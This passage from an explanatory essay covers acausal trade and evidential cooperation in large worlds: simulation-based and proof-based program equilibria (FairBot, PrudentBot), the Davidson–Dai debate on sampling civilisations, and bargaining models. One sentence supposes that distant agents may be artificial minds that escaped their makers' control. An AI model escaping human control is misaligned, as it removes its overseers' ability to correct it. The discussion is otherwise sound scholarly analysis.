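A program that always defects can still take advantage of the random cooperation. The grounded program cooperates with probability *e* and otherwise copies the defection, so the defector earns 2 × *e* + 0 × (1 − *e*) = 2*e*. Always cooperating earns 1, so defecting is no better as long as *e* is at most 1/2. Under the same condition, cooperating with probability *p* is no better either, because it earns 2*e* + *p* × (1 − 2*e*), which is at most 1.

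| *e* | Average runs in each chain | What a constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 2 | 1 |
| **0.1** | 10 | 0.2 |
| **0.01** | 100 | 0.02 |
| **0.001** | 1,000 | 0.002 |

The limit of 1/2 is the threshold for correlation strength in another form. The grounded program always cooperates with a cooperator and cooperates with a defector with probability *e*, so the correlation strength is 1 − *e*, which must be at least *c*/*b*. But a causal agent would also cooperate here, because the program it submits affects the result of the other program's simulation.

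Cutting the defector's gain to a tenth takes ten times as much computing. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld agreed that much of this computing is wasted when two such programs play each other, because they repeatedly simulate each other without gaining any information. A cleverer version could detect that its opponent is the same kind of program, infer that the chain of simulations must end in cooperation, and skip it. But a program that checks for particular opponents again depends partly on how those opponents are written.

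The method breaks down with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, each run starts 2 × (1 − *e*) new ones on average, which is 1.98 when *e* is 0.01. Ten levels down, there are more than 900 simulations on average, and the number keeps growing with each level. It stops growing only if *e* is at least 1/2, but then each program acts without simulating the others at least half the time.

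*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that simulating one opponent at random doesn't always help. In its example, player 1 can fine either of two other players for defecting. If player 1 simulates player 2 and finds a defection, player 2 may have defected unprovoked or may be punishing a defection by player 3, so player 1 doesn't know whom to fine.

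One way to guarantee that programs simulating each other eventually stop is to give them all the same list of random numbers. A program acts without simulating if the first number is below *e*. Otherwise, it removes that number and passes the rest of the list to all its simulations, so they all stop at the same depth. Simulating programs can then support any outcome that is strictly better for every player than the worst the others could impose on it. The simulations may still take a long time, because the number of runs can multiply at each level if the programs don't store their results.

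Agents in separate parts of the universe have no shared list of random numbers. If each uses its own, one may simulate a history in which player 3 defected while another simulates one in which everyone cooperated. They may then fail to punish together when only joint punishment would work. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can.

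### Proving that the other will cooperate

An agent can also predict a program by proving something about it, just as one can prove that a program always prints an even number without running it on every input. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof system is sound, FairBot can't prove that an opponent that defects will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it.

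When two FairBots meet, each finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. One might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, and about 95 percent expected defection.

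They do so because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S can also prove S. A consistent system therefore can't prove that all its own proofs are reliable, which is surprising because one would expect a sensible system to trust them. If it proved "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2", for example, it would also prove that 1 = 2.

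For FairBot, the relevant statement is "both programs cooperate", or C for short. Anyone who reads the code can prove that if C is provable, C is true, because each program would find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem then says that C is provable. The proof of the theorem, applied to this case, goes as follows:

1. Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves. Use it to build a sentence S that says, "If S is provable, then C is true."
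2. Suppose that S is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Together with S itself, this gives a proof of C.
3. If C is provable, both programs cooperate, so C is true. Steps 2 and 3 have now established that if S is provable, C is true. This is exactly what S says, so they amount to a proof of S.
4. Since S is provable, C is true.

The programs can cooperate without one of them going first and without running an endless chain of simulations. The argument is valid, though it looks circular, because the programs are written to cooperate if they find a proof that they will.

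A proof of defection can be self-fulfilling in the same way. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If two of these programs meet and search for long enough, each proves that the other will defect, so both defect. This happens even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot, since it gives opponents the benefit of the doubt. What an agent tries to prove can therefore matter more than what it does when it finds no proof.

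### Proofs of limited length

As Barasz and colleagues define it, FairBot cooperates if there is a proof, of any length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No computer program can determine for every opponent whether such a proof exists. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) limits FairBot to proofs of at most *k* characters. If the limit is too small, two FairBots find no proof and defect. Critch proves that they cooperate when both their limits are above some threshold, even if the limits differ. The result extends to many pairs of differently written programs, provided that each program's proof limit increases with the length of its opponent's code.

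Proofs can be hard to find even when their length is limited. If a program tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, its search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With 100 possible symbols, there are 10^200 strings of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the program tries the right proof first, it finishes in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that an ordinary home computer could do this with good search methods. However, a program tuned to find one proof quickly may cope less well with opponents written in unexpected ways.

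The opponent's code may also be too tangled to prove anything about, as Cooper and colleagues warn of large neural networks. FairBot would then defect even if the network would have cooperated. A simulator doesn't have this problem, because it can run a program without understanding it. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in proof-based programs rewarding only cooperation that others can verify, because this gives designers a reason to write clear code. That incentive doesn't help an agent that evolved instead of being designed.

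The two methods are compatible. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Oesterheld (2022) proves that FairBot and the grounded simulator cooperate with each other. FairBot can prove from the simulator's code that the simulator will cooperate if FairBot does, and it follows by Löb's theorem that both cooperate. Agents that want to cooperate therefore don't all need to choose the same method, which is important if they can't consult one another.

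Both programs also cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, although defecting would earn them 2 instead of 1. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and designed a program called PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself, but defects against opponents that always cooperate.

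Oesterheld is less sure that PrudentBot's defection against unconditional cooperators is an improvement. In the interview, he points out that a strategic opponent might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that first checks how the other player treats unconditional cooperators. A player who defects against the first would lose the cooperation of the second. Against naive opponents, PrudentBot's approach is probably better.

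### Predicting agents in general

One can sometimes predict a choice without modelling any particular agent. For example, one can expect a distant civilisation's mathematicians to know that there are infinitely many primes without simulating that civilisation. In the essay *Acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that trading with distant civilisations one at a time is inefficient, and that it would be better to work out what they value as a group and produce that, so that many of them would reward it at once. Simulating a million agents 100 times each would take 100 million runs, whereas one general argument might apply to all of them.

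A reader of *Acausal normalcy* thought that simulation might sometimes be worth the computing it takes, and that some civilisations would probably run simulations regardless. An agent could also combine simulation with general reasoning, by simulating a few agents to test an argument about the rest.

Reasoning about agents in general takes little computing because it ignores the details of individual agents, but those details may determine whether a trade is possible. An agent that simulates another learns how that particular agent responds to it, whereas general reasoning reveals only what agents tend to do. An agent that relies on general reasoning must still judge how strongly other agents' choices are correlated with its own.

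Large agents could make themselves easier to predict by delegating a decision to a short program. Two civilisations might each be too complicated for the other to simulate, yet both could run a program of a few pages and act on its output. They would still have to find the same program independently, and each would need a reason to believe that the other would act on the output too.

### What the methods take for granted

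| Method | What one must know about the other agent | Computing needed | What the other agent must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching the text** | Its exact source code | Very little | Use an identical program |
| **Grounded simulation** | A version of it that one can run | About 1/*e* runs with two players, and possibly far more with three | Respond to what one's own program does |
| **Proof** | Source code clear enough to prove things about | Enormous for a blind search, much less for a well-guided one | Cooperate in a way that one can verify |
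| **General reasoning** | What kinds of agent exist and how common they are | One analysis can cover many agents | Reach a similar conclusion independently |

The first three methods require an agent to know that a particular partner exists and which program that partner runs. In a program game, the rules supply this information. Civilisations that can't exchange signals have to work it out, and they can't try every possible program, because there are about 10^301 strings of only 1,000 bits. The theorems prove that mutual prediction needn't go on forever, but they assume information that agents out of contact don't have.

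Filan suggests interpreting the proofs in this work more loosely, as well-founded beliefs that agents hold about each other. Oesterheld interprets them the same way, and both accept that the mathematics may not carry over to such beliefs. Critch and colleagues move partway toward this interpretation with a program that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. When *q* is 0.9 and the programs search long enough for a proof, two of them both cooperate at least 80 percent of the time. Each program still needs a rigorous proof, though the proof is about probabilities.

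An agent might also know only part of its partner's code. Oesterheld gives the example of a player who submits a prompt to a language model. The other player may be able to read the prompt but not know the model's weights, or may know the weights but be unable to do much with them. Such a player could roughly predict the model's behaviour from similar models, but couldn't prove anything about it.

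### When one side is much weaker

A civilisation far more advanced than ours might be able to simulate us, but we couldn't simulate it. Good prediction on one side is enough in Newcomb's problem but not in a trade, where the stronger agent also has to decide whether to cooperate. It has a reason to cooperate only if the weaker agent's choice depends on whether the stronger one cooperates.

Suppose the stronger agent predicts perfectly, and the weaker one can tell with accuracy *w* whether its partner reciprocates. The weaker agent cooperates when it judges that its partner reciprocates. A stronger agent that reciprocates gets 1 whenever the weaker one judges correctly, or *w* on average. If it never reciprocates, it gets 2 whenever the weaker one judges wrongly, or 2 × (1 − *w*) on average. Reciprocating is therefore better only if *w* is above 2/3.

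If the weaker agent predicts no better than a coin toss, the stronger one averages 0.5 by reciprocating and 1 by taking without giving. It will therefore take without giving, and a weaker agent that understands this will not cooperate. Trade requires *w* to exceed *b*/(2*b* − *c*), so larger benefits make it easier. When the benefit is ten times the cost, 53 percent accuracy is enough. But the threshold is always above 50 percent, so the weaker agent needs some ability to tell honest partners from dishonest ones, however much computing the stronger agent has.

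A weaker agent doesn't necessarily need a simulation to tell whether a stronger one will reciprocate. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the stronger agent could adopt a simple policy and send the weaker one a proof that it will follow that policy. This requires communication, and a civilisation beyond our reach can't send us anything, so we have to judge from general considerations whether such civilisations tend to reciprocate. We could be right more than two-thirds of the time if there were a compelling argument that any advanced agent would accept. The dispute over cooperating with a twin is unresolved, so it is hard to be confident that anyone has found such an argument.

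We could also wait. If our descendants will be able to make much better predictions, a simulator may care more about what they will do than about what we do now.

### Davidson and Dai on sampling civilisations

The researcher Tom Davidson (2026) builds on this possibility in the forum post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*. Davidson argues that acausal traders would want to simulate a world like ours because we seem to live shortly before the point at which a civilisation can lock in deals. A simulation could show who will hold power after advanced AI is developed, what they will value and whether they will want to trade. Even people who ran such simulations for entertainment or social science could sell the results to neighbours interested in trading.

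Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, replied that nobody can yet be very sure that acausal trade happens. He argued that we have no decision theory without serious flaws to derive it from, and that the people running the simulation might follow a theory that doesn't recommend trade, or might not want anything we have. Davidson answered that we can know murder is wrong without solving ethics, and that several plausible decision theories seem to support trade. He thought that even CDT would allow trade based on simulation, presumably because an agent that may be inside the simulation can affect what the simulator does. Dai was not persuaded, because nobody had thought updatelessness worth investigating for the first half-century of decision theory.

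Davidson asked what else might prevent trade, and Dai replied that there are too many civilisations in the multiverse for anyone to simulate them all. A trader could only simulate a sample and decide how to trade from the statistics. A civilisation outside the sample could then benefit without contributing, since nobody would have checked what it did. If enough civilisations did this, trade might break down.

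Davidson replied that the number of simulators grows with the number of civilisations. If each civilisation simulates a million others, each should also be simulated about a million times. Every civilisation could then adopt a policy of helping the ones it simulates only if it sees them helping the ones *they* simulate. Davidson thought this arrangement would be stable.

Suppose that each civilisation simulates 1,000 others and can give up 1 unit of value to provide any one of them with 2. If everyone helps unconditionally, each gains 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, but a free rider would gain 2,000. Under Davidson's rule, a free rider that everyone detects gains nothing, while those who help still gain 1,000. The rule also removes the need for two civilisations to simulate each other, since A can reward B for helping C even if B has never heard of A.

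The counting argument assumes that civilisations spread their simulations fairly evenly. If they prefer partners that are powerful or easy to simulate, they will mostly simulate those and may never simulate many others. A civilisation that no one simulates would have no reason to expect a reward for helping. An evidential agent in that position might still help, because its choice would be evidence that others help too, but only if their choices were correlated strongly enough with its own, and then it wouldn't need the simulations.

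Davidson left open whether we could reach this arrangement. An arrangement in which nobody helps is also stable, because nobody sees anyone else helping and so, under the same rule, everyone withholds help. Civilisations that can't communicate might escape it by sometimes helping without first checking whether others help, as Oesterheld's grounded program does.

But the loop of simulations returns in a worse form. To see whether B follows the rule, A has to simulate B's simulations of 1,000 others, each of which simulates 1,000 more. Even with a 1 percent chance of stopping at each step, every simulation would start 990 others on average. A could save computing by checking how B treats just one partner, but might then miss that B is a free rider. A could also show B a crude stand-in for a partner, but a free rider might recognise the test.

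A would also have to interpret what it saw. If B refuses to help C, B may be a free rider, or it may be correctly punishing C for being one. Player 1 faces the same difficulty in Cooper and colleagues' game. A mistake could spread, since anyone who wrongly punishes B may look like a free rider to the next observer. Checking also takes a lot of computing. A civilisation that helped everyone without simulating anyone would avoid that computing and still look generous, but if many did this, free riding would become advantageous again.

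Davidson also suggested a more direct method. When a simulated civilisation runs its own simulations, the simulator could insert a model of its own universe among them, see how the civilisation treats it, and respond in kind. Davidson thought this would guarantee trade in both directions. The method requires a model that the simulated civilisation can't distinguish from a real trading partner. If that model includes the simulator's own simulations, the loop begins again, and something like random grounding has to end it.

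A civilisation at our stage can do little under any of these arrangements. We can't simulate anyone, so we have no record of helping those we simulate. A simulator that wanted to apply Davidson's rule to us would have to keep the simulation running until our descendants could run simulations of their own, and then see whom they helped.

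## Cooperation with agents in distant parts of a large universe

A civilisation that can't simulate other agents may still be able to cooperate with agents it can't causally affect, if they reason the way it does. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to serve the values of similar reasoners across a very large universe, because doing so is evidence that they do the same in return. Treutlein describes ECL as acausal trade that relies on similarity between agents instead of simulation. Treutlein thinks humans might be able to do this, whereas trade through simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

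Distant agents cooperate without exchanging anything. Each agent acts in its own region to serve the others' values, and its only reward is that the others serve its values in their own regions.

### What the proposal assumes

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires the universe to be very large. Astronomers can see only a finite part of it and have to infer the rest. On the largest scales they can measure, space is very nearly flat. If it is exactly flat or curves like a saddle, it is infinite unless it has an unusual shape that loops back on itself. If it curves very slightly like the surface of a sphere, it is finite but could still be vastly bigger than the part we see. No measurement can distinguish exact flatness from a slight enough curvature. Some versions of inflation, the theory that space expanded extremely fast in its first moments, imply countless further regions,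 and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics implies countless branches of history. ECL needs the world to be large in only one of these ways, so this premise is fairly well supported, although each of them involves extrapolating from what we can observe.

For cooperation to be worthwhile, the large universe must also contain many agents who reason as we do but want different things. Nobody knows how often intelligent life arises, but in a big enough universe even a tiny frequency would produce many civilisations, some very like ours. The difference in values is the harder condition to meet, because a near-copy of humanity would mostly want what we want, leaving little to trade.

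Even a weak link between us and each distant agent can matter if there are enough agents. Suppose that each of a million distant agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding by the same reasoning as we do. If these chances are independent, about 1,000 of the agents do. If they aren't, perhaps because they all depend on an assumption about reasoning that is right everywhere or wrong everywhere, the average is still 1,000, but the most likely number is zero.

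The agents must also care about what happens outside their own regions. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is for people who think, for example, that suffering is bad wherever it happens. No evidence can support or refute this premise, because it concerns what a person cares about, and many people probably care much less about remote places than about near ones. The distant partners must also care about what happens elsewhere, and they must want something we can bring about here, which rules out desires such as eating ice cream themselves.

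Treutlein adds the technical condition that the value an agent assigns to the whole universe is the sum of the values it assigns to each region. This excludes anyone who wants to raise the *average* happiness of all beings, since the value of one more happy life would depend on how happy everyone else is. It also excludes someone who wants a certain symphony to survive anywhere in the universe, because a second copy would add no value for them.

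Cooperation requires that both sides can gain from compromise. Such gains can arise for the same reasons as in ordinary trade: one region may be better suited to a partner's goal than to one's own, the first resources spent on a goal often achieve more than the last, and a single project may serve two goals at once. Gains from compromise are familiar among humans and plausible elsewhere, but not guaranteed. For example, if one civilisation wants as many statues as possible and another wants as few as possible, no compromise will help both.

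Finally, the agents need a decision theory that considers correlations between their own choices and those of strangers, as evidential decision theory (EDT) does. Philosophers disagree about this premise, as they do about Newcomb's problem. Some argue that even a small credence in EDT is enough to justify cooperating, because much more would be at stake if EDT were right.

### A trade between two sets of values

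Suppose that *N* agents hold values A and another *N* hold values B. Each agent can produce either 1 unit for its own values or 0.8 units for each of A and B. A and B each get *N* units if every agent works only for its own values, and 1.6*N* units if every agent compromises.

Let *r*(A) be the correlation strength between one A-agent's choice and another's, and *r*(B) the correlation strength between an A-agent's choice and a B-agent's. An A-agent that compromises gives up 0.2 units directly, which hardly matters if *N* is large. It also learns that other A-agents are likelier to compromise, and each of those that do costs the A values 0.2. Against this, each B-agent that compromises provides 0.8 units of A that would not otherwise exist. Compromise is therefore better when:

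0.8 × *r*(B) × *N* > 0.2 × *r*(A) × *N*

This simplifies to *r*(B)/*r*(A) > 1/4. The table applies the rule to a million agents on each side, with illustrative correlations.

| *r*(A) | *r*(B) | Expected loss through A-agents | Expected gain through B-agents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 0.01 | 2,000 | 8,000 | Compromise |
| **0.01** | 0.004 | 2,000 | 3,200 | Compromise |
| **0.01** | 0.001 | 2,000 | 800 | Own values |
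| **0.0001** | 0.00004 | 20 | 32 | Compromise |

In the last row, both correlations are far too weak to justify cooperating with a single stranger. With one partner and nobody else who shares the agent's values, the threshold *c*/*b* is 0.2/0.8, which is also 1/4. In that case, the agent is in effect comparing its correlation with the partner to its correlation with itself, which is 1. In a large universe, it compares two weak correlations, and only their ratio matters.

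This works only if the number of agents is large. If there were only 100 agents on each side and both correlations were 0.001, the A-agent would expect to lose about 0.22 units, nearly all of it from its own choice, and to gain 0.08.

The terms must also benefit both sides. If A-agents outnumber B-agents by ten to one, there are only a tenth as many B-agents to make up for the A-agents' losses, so an A-agent gains from compromising only if *r*(B) is more than 2.5 times *r*(A). If A-agents instead compromise one time in ten while B-agents always do, the bargain again works as long as each side has more than a quarter as much correlation with the other side as with its own.

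### Stronger links with like-minded agents

Correlation with agents on one's own side counts against compromise. An A-agent that works only for A gets evidence that many other A-agents are doing the same, which is good by its own values. The more closely their choices are tied to its own, the more it gives up by compromising.

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. In the two-values example, this objection can succeed even if *r*(B) is above zero. If A-agents are five times as correlated with one another as with B-agents, the ratio is 0.2, and each A-agent should work for A alone.

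*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (Jim, 2023) makes a similar case about how people prioritize good causes. Jim accepts that cooperating with correlated agents is rational in theory but doubts that it should change what anyone does. For two agents' choices to be linked, both must reject causal decision theory, process evidence in similar ways and have come across compatible evidence. Jim argues that such a match is much more likely to come from a shared origin, such as common genes or experiences, than from chance convergence, just as two animals that look and behave alike are usually related. A shared origin also shapes what agents value.

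Jim illustrates this with Alice, who plays a prisoner's dilemma after lunch. Her choice is surely better evidence of what she would have done before lunch than of what a random alien who also believes in acausal cooperation would do. But the earlier and later Alice want the same things, so they have nothing to trade. Jim thinks even the link between their choices is fragile, since Alice might respond differently to the same argument if she were in another mood or heard it from someone else.

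Supporters of ECL can answer that the agents only need to be correlated in *this* decision, not alike overall. An A-agent choosing between A and a compromise faces the same problem as a B-agent choosing between B and a compromise. The argument for compromising doesn't depend on which of the two an agent values, so an agent that decides by it gets evidence about what everyone else who considers it will do, whatever they value. If nothing else influenced the decision, *r*(B) would be about the same as *r*(A). Compromising only requires *r*(B) to be more than a quarter of *r*(A), and this threshold falls as the gains from compromise rise. If agents could produce 0.95 units for both sides instead of 0.8, a ratio above 1/19 would be enough.

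Near-copies complicate this answer because a few of them can outweigh a much larger number of agents who are only slightly similar. Suppose one A-agent in a thousand is a near-copy whose choice always matches, and the correlation with everybody else on both sides is 0.002. The average for A-agents is then about 0.003, so the ratio is about two-thirds and compromise is better. If the correlation with everybody else is only 0.0001, the average for A-agents is about 0.0011, so the ratio drops to about 1/11 and compromise is worse.

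Critics can also question whether anyone really faces the abstract choice. A person might resolve today to serve a wide range of values, and next year have to decide whether to spend money on a project that does little for their own. They will then be weighing reasons specific to their situation, so their decision is evidence mainly about people in much the same position. The resolution helps only if it binds them, and most people can't bind their future selves to an unfamiliar philosophical argument. The answer from symmetry is therefore good for an agent that decides by general principles and sticks to them, but much weaker for humans. Nobody has estimated the ratio that would settle the matter.

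### Setting the terms without talking

Real agents have many possible compromises to choose from and can't discuss which to adopt. Treutlein models the choice as a bargaining problem, although the agents don't negotiate. If one solution stands out as the most natural, agents who reason alike have some chance of picking it independently.

In an example that Treutlein adapts from Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob, in another part of the universe, has 5. Alice's utility is the total the two spend on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so spending *y* on them in either region is worth √(2*y*) to him. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

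Both do better if Bob moves one unit to Alice's goals and Alice moves half a unit to Bob's. Bob loses 0.33 utility by giving up his fifth unit but gains 1 from the first half-unit Alice spends on his goals, for a net gain of about 0.67. Alice's net gain is 0.5.

Alice and Bob can keep improving the outcome for both of them until they trade off Alice's goals against Bob's at the same rate. In general, Treutlein shows that if everyone maximises the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with a positive weight for each, no one can gain further without someone else losing. Where the available trade-offs vary smoothly, using different weights is always inefficient, so a cooperating agent can't give others whatever weight it likes and expect an efficient result.

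Oesterheld suggested weighting the agents' utility functions so that each varies equally across the possible outcomes, then adding them up. Treutlein objects that this can leave an agent worse off than no deal at all. In one example, the first player can give up 1 unit to provide the second with 3, but the second can do nothing to help the first. The two players' utilities vary equally, so the rule requires the first player to make the sacrifice, which leaves that player with no reason to join the deal.

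Treutlein prefers the *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It chooses the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains:

(*x* − *d*) × (*y* − *e*)

Here *x* and *y* are the two utilities under the deal, and *d* and *e* are what the players would get without it. In the solution, Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice a utility of 11.3 and Bob 3.84. In the two-values example with equal numbers, everyone compromises.

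The product is useful for agents who share no common measure of value. If Bob's utilities were all multiplied by a thousand, every product would be a thousand times larger, so the best outcome would be the same. Nash's solution is the only one that has this property, wastes no possible gains, treats the players alike, and gives the same answer when unchosen options are removed. Economists have also derived it from models in which impatient players take turns making offers. These results make it a reasonable guess at what distant reasoners would find, but it has rivals, such as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides gains in proportion to the most each player could gain.

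In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden looks for a joint policy that each participant expects to gain from, given how strongly it thinks its own choice is linked to the others'. An A-agent must therefore estimate *r*(A) and *r*(B), as well as the corresponding estimates a B-agent would make. Finnveden also wants the policy to be fair and easy to coordinate on, or at least to still work if other agents arrive at slightly different versions of it.

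The agent who repays a favour need not be the one who received it. If A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A, all three gain when each helps the one it can. A helps B, but the correlation that matters to A is between its own decision and C's, because only C can help A.

### Groups that do better alone

When agents have more than two sets of values among them, some may prefer a deal that excludes others. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of three players can produce 3 units for itself. The first two can each instead produce 2.5 for each of the two, or 2 for each of the three. The third can offer the others only 0.5 each. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other.

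Smaller deals can also harm those left out. In another example, three players who pursue their own goals get 5, 5 and 15, because the third benefits from what the other two happen to do. A three-way compromise would give them 6, 6 and 17. If the first two work together without the third, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. No outcome gives the first two 8 each and the third its original 15, so either the pair has a reason to leave the compromise or the third player ends up worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

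Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists if a breakaway group must allow for the outsiders making any efficient deals among themselves, even deals that don't help the group. The result rules out threats, but it doesn't protect the third player, who may still get less than 15. Treutlein therefore doubts that what everyone would do without cooperation is always the right baseline for measuring gains. This affects ordinary agents too, because Nash's formula requires a baseline and distant agents may choose different ones.

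The model usefully describes what agents would need to agree on and shows how many separate judgements have to match. Treutlein proves that if all players adopt the Nash solution, measured from what they would do without cooperation, the result is a dependency equilibrium, so the beliefs behind it can at least be consistent. But many other outcomes are also dependency equilibria, so the proof gives no reason to expect that distant agents have chosen the Nash solution in particular.

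### Partners who may not exist

Alice knew that Bob existed and what he wanted, but the agents in Armstrong's model of acausal trade lack this certainty about one another. Each agent is in a separate room and exists only with some probability. It can act only in its own room, though it may care what happens in the others. It can give up some of what it wants to provide something an agent elsewhere wants. The agents never meet, and they may not know one another's values or even how likely the others are to exist.

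To simplify the problem, Armstrong assumes that the number of rooms is finite, that the agents already have a common scale for measuring benefits, and that a fair deal benefits both sides equally. These assumptions set aside the bargaining problem that Treutlein tries to solve, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of doubt about the partner.

If partners are less likely to exist, each agent expects fewer contributions from others and so contributes less itself. The others contribute less for the same reason. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease".

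Treutlein reproduces the effect with two sets of values and a very large number of agents. Each agent thinks that any other agent probably, but not certainly, shares its values. The results depend on how quickly returns diminish. The table, calculated from Treutlein's formulas, compares square-root and logarithmic returns when each agent has a billion units of resources.

| Probability that another agent has the other values | Spent on the other values, square-root returns | Gain from trade, square-root returns | Spent on the other values, logarithmic returns | Gain from trade, logarithmic returns |
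|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| **25%** | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
| **10%** | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns, halving the probability from 50 to 25 percent removes almost seven-eighths of the gain. At 10 percent, hardly any trade is left. With logarithmic returns, the gain falls much more slowly, because a small share of the resources provides most of the value of the whole. For example, 100 million units are worth 89 percent as much as a billion. Treutlein connects this case to Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which resources are so plentiful that reaching a deal matters far more than getting the larger share.

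No one knows whether distant agents' values have diminishing returns to resources. A civilisation that wants as many happy lives as possible may get almost the same return from its last resources as from its first. If so, it would gain little from this kind of trade, however many resources it had.

In Treutlein's model, a large number of civilisations doesn't make up for long odds, because a larger universe also contains more agents who share one's values and would give something up by compromising. Once the numbers are large, only the weight of these agents relative to those with other values matters. Treutlein also shows that uncertainty about whether other agents reason similarly has the same effect as uncertainty about whether they exist. DiGiovanni's objection could therefore shrink the gains from cooperation as well as rule out some trades. An agent that believes it is only weakly correlated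 with those who hold other values should give them less and expect less from them.

These results assume that all the agents began with the same prior before learning their own values. Treutlein warns that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or undermine the analysis altogether. The same is true if there are nearly as many sets of values as agents, since no large group would then share the same values.

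### Estimating what distant agents want

An agent willing to cooperate still has to know whom to help and how. Oesterheld raised this difficulty at the outset, in a passage that Jim quotes, noting that ECL seems to give no guidance on how to vote on mass surveillance, abortion, marijuana or the death penalty. We have never observed another civilisation, so we have to estimate the values of other civilisations from general considerations.

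We have a few clues about what distant agents value. Agents who take part in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) must care about what happens far away, so they are more likely to value happiness or the absence of suffering than the customs of one planet. Civilisations that evolved probably faced some of the same pressures as ours, and human history may show which values tend to spread as societies grow richer and learn more. Most goals are also easier to reach with more resources and options, so distant agents may want those too. None of this is strong evidence, because we have only one history to study. If many distant agents are artificial minds that escaped their makers' control, their goals may also have little to do with evolution.

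Jim grants that we can learn something from such clues about acausal cooperators in general but denies that we can learn much about the ones who matter. A person is correlated only with cooperators whose histories led them to reason as that person does. Their values needn't be typical, and predicting those values would require tracing how small differences in history change what people come to believe. Jim thinks the necessary simulations would use more resources than the trade could return, and that relying on cruder guesses would probably be wasteful. On this view, it is sensible to start by acting as one would have anyway.

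The two-values example can show how much ignorance is tolerable. Suppose that an attempt to compromise always costs 0.2 units of one's own values but benefits the intended partners only with probability *h*, because one may have misjudged what they want. Similar reasoners elsewhere are presumably just as likely to misjudge. Compromise then pays only when:

*r*(B)/*r*(A) > 1/(4*h*)

If half of all attempts succeed, the required ratio doubles to 1/2. If only a quarter succeed, B-agents must be more correlated with A-agents than A-agents are with one another, which is very hard to believe. Mistakes that did harm would raise the required ratio further. Poor knowledge of distant agents' values and weak correlation with those agents therefore compound each other, so an optimist about cooperation has to be fairly confident both of knowing those values and of being correlated with the agents who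 hold them.

But an agent doesn't need to identify each partner's values exactly. If an action benefits nine out of ten plausible sets of values, *h* is 0.9 even if the agent doesn't know which of them its partners hold. The required ratio is then about 0.28, close to the original 1/4. Ignorance of distant agents' values makes advice about abortion or marijuana useless, because nobody can say which policy those agents would favour. It matters less for actions that help almost everyone, if there are any that go beyond what we would do for our own reasons.

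### What a person might do differently

Oesterheld argues that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) makes it less attractive to campaign for one's own values at the expense of others. Treutlein explains that someone who campaigns gets evidence that similar people with opposing values are campaigning too, so their efforts may largely cancel out. A supporter of ECL would put more effort into projects that several moral views can endorse.

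Finnveden's essay *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* recommends giving more weight to other people's "universe-wide" values, meaning what they want for the universe as a whole. A donor who cares mostly about reducing suffering might give some support to people who want a flourishing civilisation, especially if those people would do the same if the positions were reversed. The recommendation would not cover values that concern only the holder's own life or neighbourhood, since distant agents can do nothing to further them and so have nothing to trade.

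Much of this advice has ordinary support, since people already have reasons to tolerate rival views, avoid wasteful contests and hedge against being wrong about morality. ECL changes what they should do only when a sacrifice beyond what those reasons support would benefit distant agents' values more than it harmed one's own. Such cases may exist, but it is hard to name one with confidence. In practice, ECL adds a little to the ordinary reasons, but not enough to justify giving up much of what one values.

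A person who accepts this might try to leave the decision to someone better informed. Treutlein suggests that if the potential gains are vast, it matters more that future AI systems share the views on decision theory and ECL that humans would reach after careful reflection. Such systems might be far better than humans at estimating the values of distant agents and finding good compromises. If they raised *h* from 0.25 to 0.9, the required ratio would fall from 1 to 0.28. Treutlein also warns that promoting ECL could worsen other risks from advanced AI.

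Research on the question has continued since Oesterheld's paper, but it remains a minor field. Some of the work took place at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group whose *Overview* lists publications up to 2025 and adds that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is "not currently one of our research priorities".

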